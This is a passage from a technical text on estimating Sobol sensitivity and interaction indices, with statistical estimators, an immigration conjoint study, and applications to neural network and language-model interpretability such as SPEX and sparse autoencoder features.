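2·Y·E[Y | S] − E[Y | S]² − M(S)

The influence function of the ratio M(S)/Var(Y) is the influence function of M(S) divided by Var(Y), plus a term for the row's effect on the denominator. The influence function of the interaction index adds and subtracts those of its four ratios, with the same signs as in the index.

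Influence functions average to zero under the true distribution. If one computes them from a fitted regression and averages them over new data, the result is generally not zero, and it estimates how far off the plug-in estimate is. The one-step estimator adds this average to the plug-in estimate. For a single mean square, M(S) cancels, which leaves the average of

2·Y·(fitted average) − (fitted average)²

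The expected value of this expression is M(S) minus the mean squared error of the fitted average. A 10% error in the fitted average therefore causes a bias of 1% instead of 19%, and the numerator in the example becomes 1.98.

The correction must use rows that the regression has not seen. A flexible model can memorize its training outcomes, and on those rows it would appear to need no correction, even though it counts noise as explained variance. Zhang and Gao use cross-fitting, which keeps the two roles separate but still uses every row:

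1. Split the rows at random into a few folds, for example five.
2. For each fold, fit the regressions on the other four.
3. For each row in the fold that was left out, add its influence function to the plug-in estimate.
4. Average these values over all rows. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error.

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate then contains the true value in about 95% of large samples, if the regression errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 rows, n^(−1/4) is 0.1. A regression error of that size leaves a bias of about 0.01, which is as large as a typical standard error, so the regression error has to be smaller than 0.1. The corrections for SHAP summaries described earlier use the same principle.

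*iLOCO* (2025) builds on LOCO, which refits a model without one feature and measures how much the prediction error increases. With squared error and the best possible models, that increase is the numerator of the feature's total index. *iLOCO* extends the comparison to pairs of features and gives confidence intervals that need no assumptions about the distribution of the data.

### Using the independence of the features

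The one-step estimator above does not use the fact that the features are independent. Zhang and Gao derive a second version that does, and its standard error in large samples is never larger. The running example shows where the gain comes from. Write e for the error in Y. The influence function of the interaction's numerator works out to three terms:

| Term | Source of the error in the estimate | Variance |
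|---|---|---|
| 2·e·W1·W2·(1 + W3) | Noise in the outcomes | 24 |
| −4·W1·W2 | Chance correlation between W1 and W2 in the sample | 16 |
| 2·W3 | Chance excess of rows with W3 = +1, where the interaction is stronger | 4 |

The first version contains all three terms. The second omits the chance correlation, which an analyst can ignore if they know that W1 and W2 are independent. With 1,000 rows, this lowers the standard error of the numerator from 0.21 to 0.17. An analyst who also knows the exact distribution of the features, as in an experiment with published assignment probabilities, can drop the last term too, which lowers the standard error to 0.15.

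The efficient version requires more nuisance functions, which the analyst must learn only to compute the estimate. The first version requires regressions on all the features and on fewer features. The efficient version also requires the average of Y² for each combination of features, the distribution of every feature, and several averages of products given one feature at a time. In a small sample, the combined errors in these functions can outweigh the gain in efficiency.

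Zhang and Gao compared the two versions in a simulation with three independent standard normal features and the outcome

Y = W1³ + W2³ + W3³ + W1·W2² + σ·W1²·W3 + noise

The coefficient σ controls the interaction of W1 and W3. With the true nuisance functions, the 95% intervals of both versions had the right coverage over 1,000 trials, and the efficient version varied less. With nuisance functions learned from the data, the efficient version still varied less for total indices over 100 trials, though by a smaller margin. For the interaction of W1 and W3 it did worse on every measure:

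| Version | Bias | Standard deviation times sample size | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring independence | 0.07 | 2.58 | 83% |
| Using independence | −0.11 | 2.87 | 79% |

With only 100 trials, the difference between 83% and 79% could be chance, but the shortfall from 95% is too large for that. An interaction is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. If σ is 1, the four mean squares are 63, 37, 39 and 15, and the interaction is 63 − 37 − 39 + 15 = 2. A 4% error in the first mean square would be larger than the interaction.

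Zhang and Gao recommend the simpler version unless the analyst is confident in the learned functions. Even then, their simulation suggests that intervals for interactions are too narrow, so a published 95% interval of this kind probably has coverage closer to 80% unless the sample is large or the outcome is easy to predict.

### When the true index is zero

If W1 has no effect on Y, the regressions with and without W1 are the same function, so their influence functions cancel in every row. The influence function of W1's total index is therefore zero everywhere, and the usual normal approximation fails. The same thing happens when estimating the square of a mean that is zero. Small errors in the mean have no first-order effect on its square, so the estimate is close to zero but not normally distributed. For the total index, the remaining error depends mostly on the errors of the regressions,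 and the usual standard error does not describe it.

This is a problem because researchers often want to know first whether a feature matters at all. One remedy is sample splitting, which estimates M(all features) on one half of the data and M(-W1) on the other. The errors of the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer cancel, which makes the difference approximately normal but the confidence interval much wider. For example, if Y = W2 + noise, where both terms are standard normal and W1 is irrelevant, splitting 1,000 rows gives W1's total index a 95% interval of about 15 percentage points on either side. A second remedy adds a small random number to the estimate, which also restores a normal distribution but makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and Gao also mention a 2023 estimator by Aaron Hudson that is more precise when the index is exactly zero, but its confidence intervals are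 not valid for indices close to zero.

Their own solution is a randomization test, an idea that goes back to Ronald Fisher. A total index of zero means that changing W1 would not change anyone's outcome. If that is true, and W1 is independent of the other features, shuffling the W1 column among the rows gives a dataset that was just as likely as the real one. The analyst shuffles the column many times, refits the regressions and recomputes the estimate each time. With B shuffles, the p-value is

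(1 + number of shuffles with an estimate at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

For example, if the real estimate is larger than the estimates from all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. The test's false positive rate stays at the chosen level for any sample size, without splitting the data or adding noise. The test takes a lot of computing because each shuffle requires a new set of regressions.

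Zhang and Gao combine the test with the confidence interval. If the test does not reject zero at the 5% level, they report the single value 0. Otherwise they report the one-step interval. This procedure covers the true value often enough when the index is exactly zero or large enough for the test to detect it almost always, but it can mislead for values in between. If a feature's true index is 0.5% and the test detects it in 40% of samples, the procedure wrongly reports exactly 0 in the other 60%. Zhang and Gao also offer an alternative that reports every value from 0 upward when the test does not reject. This avoids the error but puts no upper limit on the size of the effect.

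Interactions behave differently at zero. Let Y = W1 + W2 + noise, where all three terms are independent and standard normal. The total interaction index is 0, but its influence function is

−2·W1·W2 / Var(Y)

which is not zero. The estimate is therefore approximately normal around 0, with a standard error of about 0.022 in a sample of 900. What it picks up is the chance correlation between W1 and W2. An earlier section showed that the formula gives −ρ for the sum of two features with correlation ρ. Here the sample correlation has the same effect, reduced to two thirds because noise makes up a third of Var(Y).

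So the ordinary confidence interval works for this interaction even though its true value is zero, but only with the estimator that ignores independence. The efficient estimator removes the chance correlation, which leaves an influence function of zero, so its normal approximation fails. The simpler estimator's normal approximation also fails if W1 has no effect of any kind, because the estimator's influence function for the interaction of W1 and W2 is then zero as well.

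The randomization test cannot replace the interval here. Shuffling W1 removes both its own effect and its interactions, so the test would reject the null hypothesis even for two features that matter separately but do not interact. The test can only rule out interactions, because a feature with a total index of zero has none.

### An experiment on immigration

Zhang and Gao applied their method to an experiment by Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto in which 1,396 Americans played the role of immigration officials. Each participant saw five pairs of fictional immigrants with randomly chosen attributes and picked one from each pair to admit, for a total of 13,960 profiles.

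The design excluded some combinations of feature values. For example, doctors needed at least two years of college, and people fleeing persecution had to come from countries where persecution was plausible. Zhang and Gao therefore treated education and profession as one feature, and country of origin and reason for applying as another. They used the simpler one-step estimator. Because choices by the same respondent may be related, they kept each respondent's rows in the same fold and computed standard errors across respondents.

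| Attribute | Total index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans | 0.0884 | 0.0751 to 0.1016 |
| Education and profession | 0.0579 | 0.0471 to 0.0687 |
| Prior trips to the US | 0.0366 | 0.0275 to 0.0457 |
| Language | 0.0319 | 0.0240 to 0.0398 |
| Job experience | 0.0164 | 0.0109 to 0.0219 |
| Origin and reason for applying | 0.0155 | 0.0101 to 0.0210 |
| Gender | 0.0012 | −0.0003 to 0.0026 |

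These indices add up to 0.25, so all the attributes together explain at most about a quarter of the variance in the choices. The rest comes partly from the respondents' own preferences and the other profile in the pair. Gender was the only attribute whose index Zhang and Gao could not distinguish from zero. Its p-value in the randomization test was 1, so every shuffle gave an estimate at least as large as the real one. Without ties, this would be rare even for an irrelevant attribute. Zhang and Gao warn that the test's guarantee depends on the shuffles matching the experiment's actual randomization. They did not have the details of that randomization, so their shuffles may not match it.

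They also report three interactions with job plans. The table's last column comes from a separate test by Dae Woong Ham, Kosuke Imai and Lucas Janson, which has a different null hypothesis.

| Job plans and | Total interaction index | 95% interval | p-value in the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior trips to the US | −0.0002 | −0.0032 to 0.0029 | 0.50 |
| Job experience | 0.0014 | −0.0006 to 0.0034 | 0.01 |
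| Language | 0.0010 | −0.0017 to 0.0038 | 0.10 |

All of the intervals include zero. The data are compatible with respondents simply adding up an immigrant's good and bad points, but also with interactions that a political scientist would care about. Because half of the profiles were chosen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and the total interaction index equals the average squared double difference. The upper limit for job plans and job experience is 0.0034. Its square root is 0.058, so the effect of job plans on the chance of admission could typically differ by about 6 percentage points between one level of experience and another. By the same kind of calculation, redrawing an immigrant's job plans changes the chance of admission by about 21 points. Squaring makes moderate interactions look tiny as shares of variance. Even larger interactions are possible if the intervals are too narrow,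 as they were in the simulation.

The method assumes that a respondent's error is the same whatever profile they see, which cannot hold exactly when the outcome is yes or no. The estimates then describe the average choice for each profile, so interactions can also cancel across respondents. If a job contract made experience more important to half of the respondents and less important to the other half by the same amount, the average would show no interaction.

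The separate test gives some evidence that job plans and job experience interact. Its p-value is 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 resamples, and it is still just below 0.05 when multiplied by five to correct for the five pairs tested. A third analysis gives little support. It estimated 66 interactions between particular levels of two attributes, such as being a doctor and having a job contract. Two were significant at the 5% level, while about three would be expected by chance alone.

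### Estimates from neighboring rows

The methods so far first fit a regression. Another family of estimators uses the idea behind pick-freeze, which compares two outcomes that share the values of some features. In a dataset with continuous features, no two rows have exactly the same value, but many have similar values.

The rank-based estimator does this for one feature. Sort the rows by W1 and pair each row with the next one, and the last with the first. The two rows in a pair have almost the same W1 and unrelated values of everything else. The first-order index of W1 is then approximately

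(average product of the two outcomes in a pair − squared average of Y) / variance of Y

Sorting the same rows by W2 gives the index of W2, and the same works for each remaining input, so one dataset is enough for all the first-order indices. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* adapts this method from a correlation coefficient by Sourav Chatterjee and proves that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the function is smooth and bounded.

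The estimator is also useful when the analyst can query the model, because it does not split the runs among the features. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* compares it with pick-freeze on a standard test function with six features, using 700 model runs and 500 repetitions. For the most important feature, the mean squared error was 0.0010, against 0.0096 for pick-freeze. For the other features, it was about six times smaller than with pick-freeze. Small indices are still hard to estimate. For the least important feature, the typical error of the rank-based estimate was about as large as the true index, which is about 0.04.

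Estimating interactions requires rows that are close in several features at once, and sorting cannot find them. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, use nearest neighbors instead (this is Anirban Chatterjee, not Sourav). For a set of features S, they multiply each row's outcome by the average outcome of the few rows closest to it in those features. The average of these products estimates M(S). Subtracting the squared mean outcome and dividing by the outcome's variance gives the closed index. For a pair of features, subtracting their two first-order indices from the pair's closed index gives the pure interaction index.

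Computing the estimate takes little longer than sorting the data and doesn't require fitting or tuning a regression. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value and that, for two single features, its error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. They do not derive a confidence interval for it. Their normal approximation is for a single closed index whose true value is zero, which allows a test of whether a set of features affects the average outcome at all. Like every pure index, the interaction estimate would miss the interaction of W1 and W3 in the running example.

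Neighbors are poorly suited to estimating the total interaction index when there are many features, because the index requires M(-W1), and so rows that are close in every feature but one. In the rank-based method, the average product is too low by half the average squared difference between the expected outcomes of paired rows, and nearest neighbors have a similar bias. With 10,000 rows, the nearest row in two features is about 1% of each feature's range away, but in ten features it is about 40% away. For a smooth function, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error only for sets of up to three features. *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels* (da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues, 2023) notes the same limit in its review of earlier work.

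Da Veiga and colleagues overcome this limit with a kernel estimator, which averages over all nearby rows and weights them by distance. They choose the weights, some of them negative, so that the leading parts of the bias cancel. The estimate is then approximately normal for sets of any size. Because this holds jointly for several sets, it also applies to interaction indices, except where the leading error vanishes as described above. The method requires a strong assumption about smoothness. Roughly, the function must have more derivatives than half the number of features in the set, so M(-W1) with ten features requires more than four.

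*Efficient influence functions for Sobol' indices under two designs of experiments* (2024) notes that the most accurate estimators from recorded data generally need either few inputs or a very smooth relationship. The one-step estimator has the same limitation, because in the worst case a regression on d features reaches the required n^(−1/4) rate only if the function has more than d/2 derivatives, as the kernel estimator also requires. A learning algorithm can do better than this worst case when the outcome depends on only a few of the features, or mostly on their separate effects. Nearest-neighbor estimators don't have this advantage, because an irrelevant feature counts as much toward the distance between two rows as an important one.

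## Interaction shares measured in neural networks

A network that classifies small photographs can have thousands of inputs, far too many to list the interaction of every set. The mean dimension, the variance-weighted average size of the parts of the Sobol decomposition, summarizes them all in one number:

mean dimension = (sum of |S|·Var(fS) over all sets S) / Var(f)

In the running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, the mean dimension is (1·4 + 1·1 + 2·1 + 3·1)/7 = 10/7. This equals the sum of the three total indices, because each part counts toward the total index of every feature it contains. An analyst therefore needs only the K total indices to compute the mean dimension, not all 2^K − 1 parts.

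An additive function has mean dimension 1. The excess over 1 is an upper bound on the share of variance due to interactions, because every interaction involves at least two features and so adds at least its own share of the variance to the excess. In the example, the excess is 3/7 and interactions account for 2/7 of the variance.

### A digit classifier

The first measurements are of networks that are small by current standards. The digit classifier that Hoyt and Owen used to compare sampling designs recognizes 98.5% of new images. It computes a score for each of the ten digits. A final softmax step exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to give ten probabilities. Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of every score and every probability.

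They drew all pixels independently, from 13 distributions in turn. The table gives the range over the ten digits.

| Source of pixel values | Scores, before softmax | Probabilities, after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white with equal chance | 1.66 to 1.79 | 8.7 to 18.7, except digit 1 |
| Any shade of gray | 1.61 to 1.71 | 5.6 to 9.9, except digit 1 |
| The same pixel in all images | 1.70 to 1.90 | 3.4 to 8.8 |
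| The same pixel in images of the digit being scored | 1.56 to 1.92 | 2.9 to 4.2 |
| The same pixel in images of one other digit | 1.35 to 1.90 | 2.8 to 36.1 |

For the probability of digit 1, the mean dimension estimates in the first two rows were 936 and 4,109, although a function of 784 pixels cannot have a mean dimension above 784. That probability hardly varies across random images, so the calculation divides by a variance close to zero.

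The mean dimension of the scores never exceeds 1.92, so at least 8% of the variance of each score is additive, and interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1%. Most of the interaction in the probabilities comes from softmax, because exponentiating turns sums into products. For example, the sum of ten features that are +1 or −1 has mean dimension 1, but its exponential has mean dimension 3.7. Hoyt and Owen also mapped the indices for each pixel. When pixels were drawn from images of zeros, a spot just left of the center was involved in the most interactions for the probability of a zero. The same spot was much fainter in the map for the score.

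The scores barely change across the 13 distributions. But pixels are independent in all 13, and the resulting images look like noise or a blurred digit.

### Layers, activation functions and architectures

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, start from real images and replace one pixel at a time with its value in another image. This is marginal redrawing, so correlation between pixels distorts the estimated mean dimension. For the function W1 + W2, where the two inputs have correlation 0.5, the method gives 2/3, below the lowest possible mean dimension of 1.

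To deal with this, they switch to principal components, which are weighted pixel sums that are uncorrelated across the dataset. They add a layer in front of the trained network that turns components back into pixels. The predictions stay the same, but the components are now the inputs and can vary one at a time.

Uncorrelated components can still be dependent, however, and some of the layer averages Hahn and colleagues report are as low as 0.79. Changing the inputs also changes what counts as an interaction. If W1 and W2 are independent standard normal features, W1·W2 is a pure interaction with mean dimension 2. Written in terms of their sum and difference, the same function is ((W1 + W2)² − (W1 − W2)²)/4, which is additive and has mean dimension 1.

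They used this method to compare image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The output they analyzed was the negative log-probability of the correct class.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
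| ResNet-101 | 7.91 and 8.06 | 19.2% and 21.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

The number in each of the last six networks' names is its number of layers. Among the ResNets, mean dimension increases with depth up to about 50 layers, then levels off. Hahn and colleagues report two values for ResNet-101, so the small differences among the three deepest networks probably mean little. Mean dimension rose during training in every network, and LeNet-5 developed most of its interactions earliest.

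To see where interactions arise, researchers treated each neuron as an output and averaged the mean dimension over each layer. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, created interactions, while layers that only add up their inputs created none. In a network with random weights and 200 independent inputs, the mean dimension was 1.86 with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and 1.05 with the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent. The difference probably arises because the hyperbolic tangent is nearly a straight line for small inputs. In LeNet-5, the average rose most in the final step, which turns the network's scores into the log-probability of the correct class. It went from 0.89 to 2.69 with ReLU and from 1.15 to 3.18 with the hyperbolic tangent. Much of the measured interaction therefore comes from the choice of output, as in the digit classifier.

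Later studies often replace pixels with fewer, more meaningful features. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies several alterations to an image at once and computes Sobol indices of single neurons with respect to those alterations.

### Masking regions of one image

A mean dimension describes a network over a distribution of inputs. Explaining why a network labeled one photograph as a lynx requires a different set of features. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) divides the photograph into an 11 by 11 grid and uses 121 random numbers between 0 and 1 as the features, one for each region. A region is unchanged at 1, a uniform shade at 0, and partly faded in between.

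The Sobol decomposition applies no matter how strongly the pixels are correlated, because the analyst draws the numbers independently. Fel and colleagues estimate the first-order and total indices with quasi-random points and Jansen's formula, running the network 3,936 times per image. Comparing the two indices showed, for example, that the tips of the ears in the lynx photograph mattered only when an eye was visible. The total index has no sign, so a signed version adds the direction the prediction moves when only the region being scored is hidden.

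One benchmark deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how quickly the network's confidence falls. Lower scores are better. RISE is an earlier black-box method that switches regions on and off at random, and the integrated gradients method needs access to the network's internals.

| Network | Total Sobol index | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
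| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.095 |
| EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.091 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.093 |

The Sobol method beat RISE on all four networks with half as many runs, but lost to integrated gradients on three. In a second benchmark, a method succeeds if its top-ranked pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. On Pascal VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, the signed version succeeded 89.8% of the time and RISE 86.9%. Both benchmarks test the ranking of single regions, so neither shows whether the method measures interactions correctly.

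The distribution of the masks made a large difference for text. Fel and colleagues kept a word if its random number was above 0.5, which removed about half of each film review. On a deletion test with the language model BERT, the method scored 0.662, worse than the 0.531 from removing one word at a time. When they lowered the threshold to 0.05, which removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527.

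*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) keeps the random image masks but replaces variance with a general measure of statistical dependence between each region's mask and the output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the Sobol method again as a tool for large vision models.

### Words as features with two values

For a language model, the simplest feature is whether a word is present. Let Wi be +1 if word i is in the input and −1 if a neutral token replaces it. The same coding works for sentences, retrieved documents or internal components that can be switched off. The prediction for a given text is then a function f of K binary features.

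Any such function is a sum of products of features, as the running example is:

f = sum over all sets S of F(S) · (product of the features in S)

The numbers F(S) are called Fourier coefficients. Each F(S) is the average, over all 2^K masks, of f multiplied by the product of the features in S.

Suppose each word is masked independently with probability 1/2. The product of the Wi over any nonempty set S then has mean 0 and variance 1. Because Wi² = 1, multiplying the products for two different sets gives another such product, which has mean 0, so the products are uncorrelated. They therefore work like the polynomials in polynomial chaos. The Fourier coefficient F(S) times the product for S is the Sobol part of S, which has variance F(S)², so F(S)² / Var(f) is the pure interaction index of S.

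With other odds, the features no longer have mean 0 and the squares lose this meaning. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a general formula. If each feature is present with probability p, then

variance of the part of S = (p·(1 − p))^|S| · (average difference over S)²

For a pair, the difference is a double difference, meaning the effect of one member when the other is present minus its effect when the other is absent. In the running example, this double difference averages 4 for W1 and W2, so with p = 1/2 the variance is 4²/16 = 1.

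The choice of p can change the answer completely. Suppose a model's output is 1 if it sees both of two words and 0 otherwise. The interaction share is (1 − p)/(1 + p):

| Chance of keeping each word | Interaction share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% |

If either word is enough, the order reverses. Removing each word with probability one half keeps the mathematics simple, but people don't write texts with half of the words missing.

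The replacement for a missing input also matters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that zeros or averages can add false information, such as gray dots in an image, and that blurring removes only fine detail. It recommends a special mask token for text and argues that this keeps inputs within the model's normal range. This claim seems optimistic when many words are masked at once.

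### Interactions between words and sentences

A 100-word input has 2^100 Fourier coefficients, one for each set of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few are large. Its algorithm chooses masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into a few hundred groups and reveals only the sum of each group. If large coefficients are rare, most groups contain at most one. Further masks flip the sign of a coefficient according to which words its set contains, and the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code of the kind used in telecommunications protects this step against noise from the small coefficients.

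Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding. The output was the positive-review score for DistilBERT and the log-probability of the model's original answer for Llama. The table shows the share of variance that each kind of fit explains on new masks, which keep or remove each feature with equal probability.

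| Task and length | Additive | With pairs | With sets of three | With sets of four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | | | 93% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | | | 57% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | | | 58% |

Subtracting the additive column from 100% gives an estimate of the interaction share. It is about 16% for short reviews and 62% for short HotpotQA problems. For the HotpotQA problems, a fit that includes interactions among up to four features still leaves 16% of the variance unexplained. A question that needs facts from several sentences should produce interactions, since one fact is of little use without the others. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, which were too long for the fits with pairs, SPEX explained 71% of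 the variance, compared with 59% for an additive fit.

SPEX also identifies which features interact. GPT-4o mini answered a harmless variant of the trolley problem incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the problem.

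In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) considers SPEX easy to transfer to other models but notes that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, which list the relevant text but not how the pieces combine.

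SPEX needs roughly 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per text at the setting used in the table. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold. Large interactions tend to have subsets with large coefficients. In 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from a top interaction were also among the top coefficients. Boosted trees learn such functions well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on random masks and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The trees do worse when interactions appear without their subsets, for the same reason that REPID could not find a first split for W3.

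Butler and colleagues also applied the method within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating its attention heads, the components that move information between words, as features. They switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero and explained the resulting changes in the model's accuracy on history questions. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three separately. Interactions made up a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Using these interactions to decide which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than using an additive fit.

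### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often interpret each direction as a concept and call it a feature. The layers that process this sum afterward are not additive, and Ma and colleagues measured how much interaction between features they create.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed each with probability 1/2, leaving the rest of the internal state unchanged. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a behavior, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of features, fitted an additive and a pairwise model to 256 of them, and tested both models on the other 128. The additive residual is the share of variance that the additive model leaves unexplained,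 and the pairwise residual is the share that the pairwise model leaves unexplained. In the running example, these would be 2/7 and 1/7.

Across six behaviors in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), the median additive residual at the main layers ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%, so the features acted almost additively. Pairwise interactions usually explained most of the residual. For example, they explained 83% of it for factual recall in Mistral-7B, but only 28% for a number-comparison task in Gemma-3 4B.

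These figures probably understate the role of pairs. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients. By a standard approximation, fitting that many to 256 measurements roughly doubles the model's residual on new subsets. By the same approximation, the residual should fall by 17% when measurements increase from 224 to 256, and Ma and colleagues saw a fall of about that size. They warn against treating the pairwise residual as precise.

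The result also depends on the coordinates, as it did for principal components. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random rotations of them that span the same space and have the same sum. The autoencoder's features had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 comparisons. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral-7B (2.2% against 12.0%) and negligible for number comparison in the same model (6.5% against 6.6%).

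Residuals were usually higher in earlier layers. For copying a name in Mistral-7B, the residual was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. Random rotations showed a similar drop in most cases, so part of the decline must come from having fewer layers left to create interactions.

Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues steered a model by adding directions instead of removing them. They tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, spread over 16 layers, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model had a residual of 64% and the pairwise model 39%. The pairwise model also ranked new combinations better, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.59 for the additive model. Within single subjects, however, the pairwise model had the larger residual in five of the 14, including law and physics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so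 the accuracies are coarse.

Ma and colleagues tested whether their results held under different interventions. Keeping each feature with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5 did not change the pairwise model's advantage in any of nine settings. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the additive residual in eight of the nine, which is consistent with smaller disturbances keeping the later layers closer to linear. The number of features mattered most for steering, where the additive residual rose from 26% with six directions to 79% with 20.
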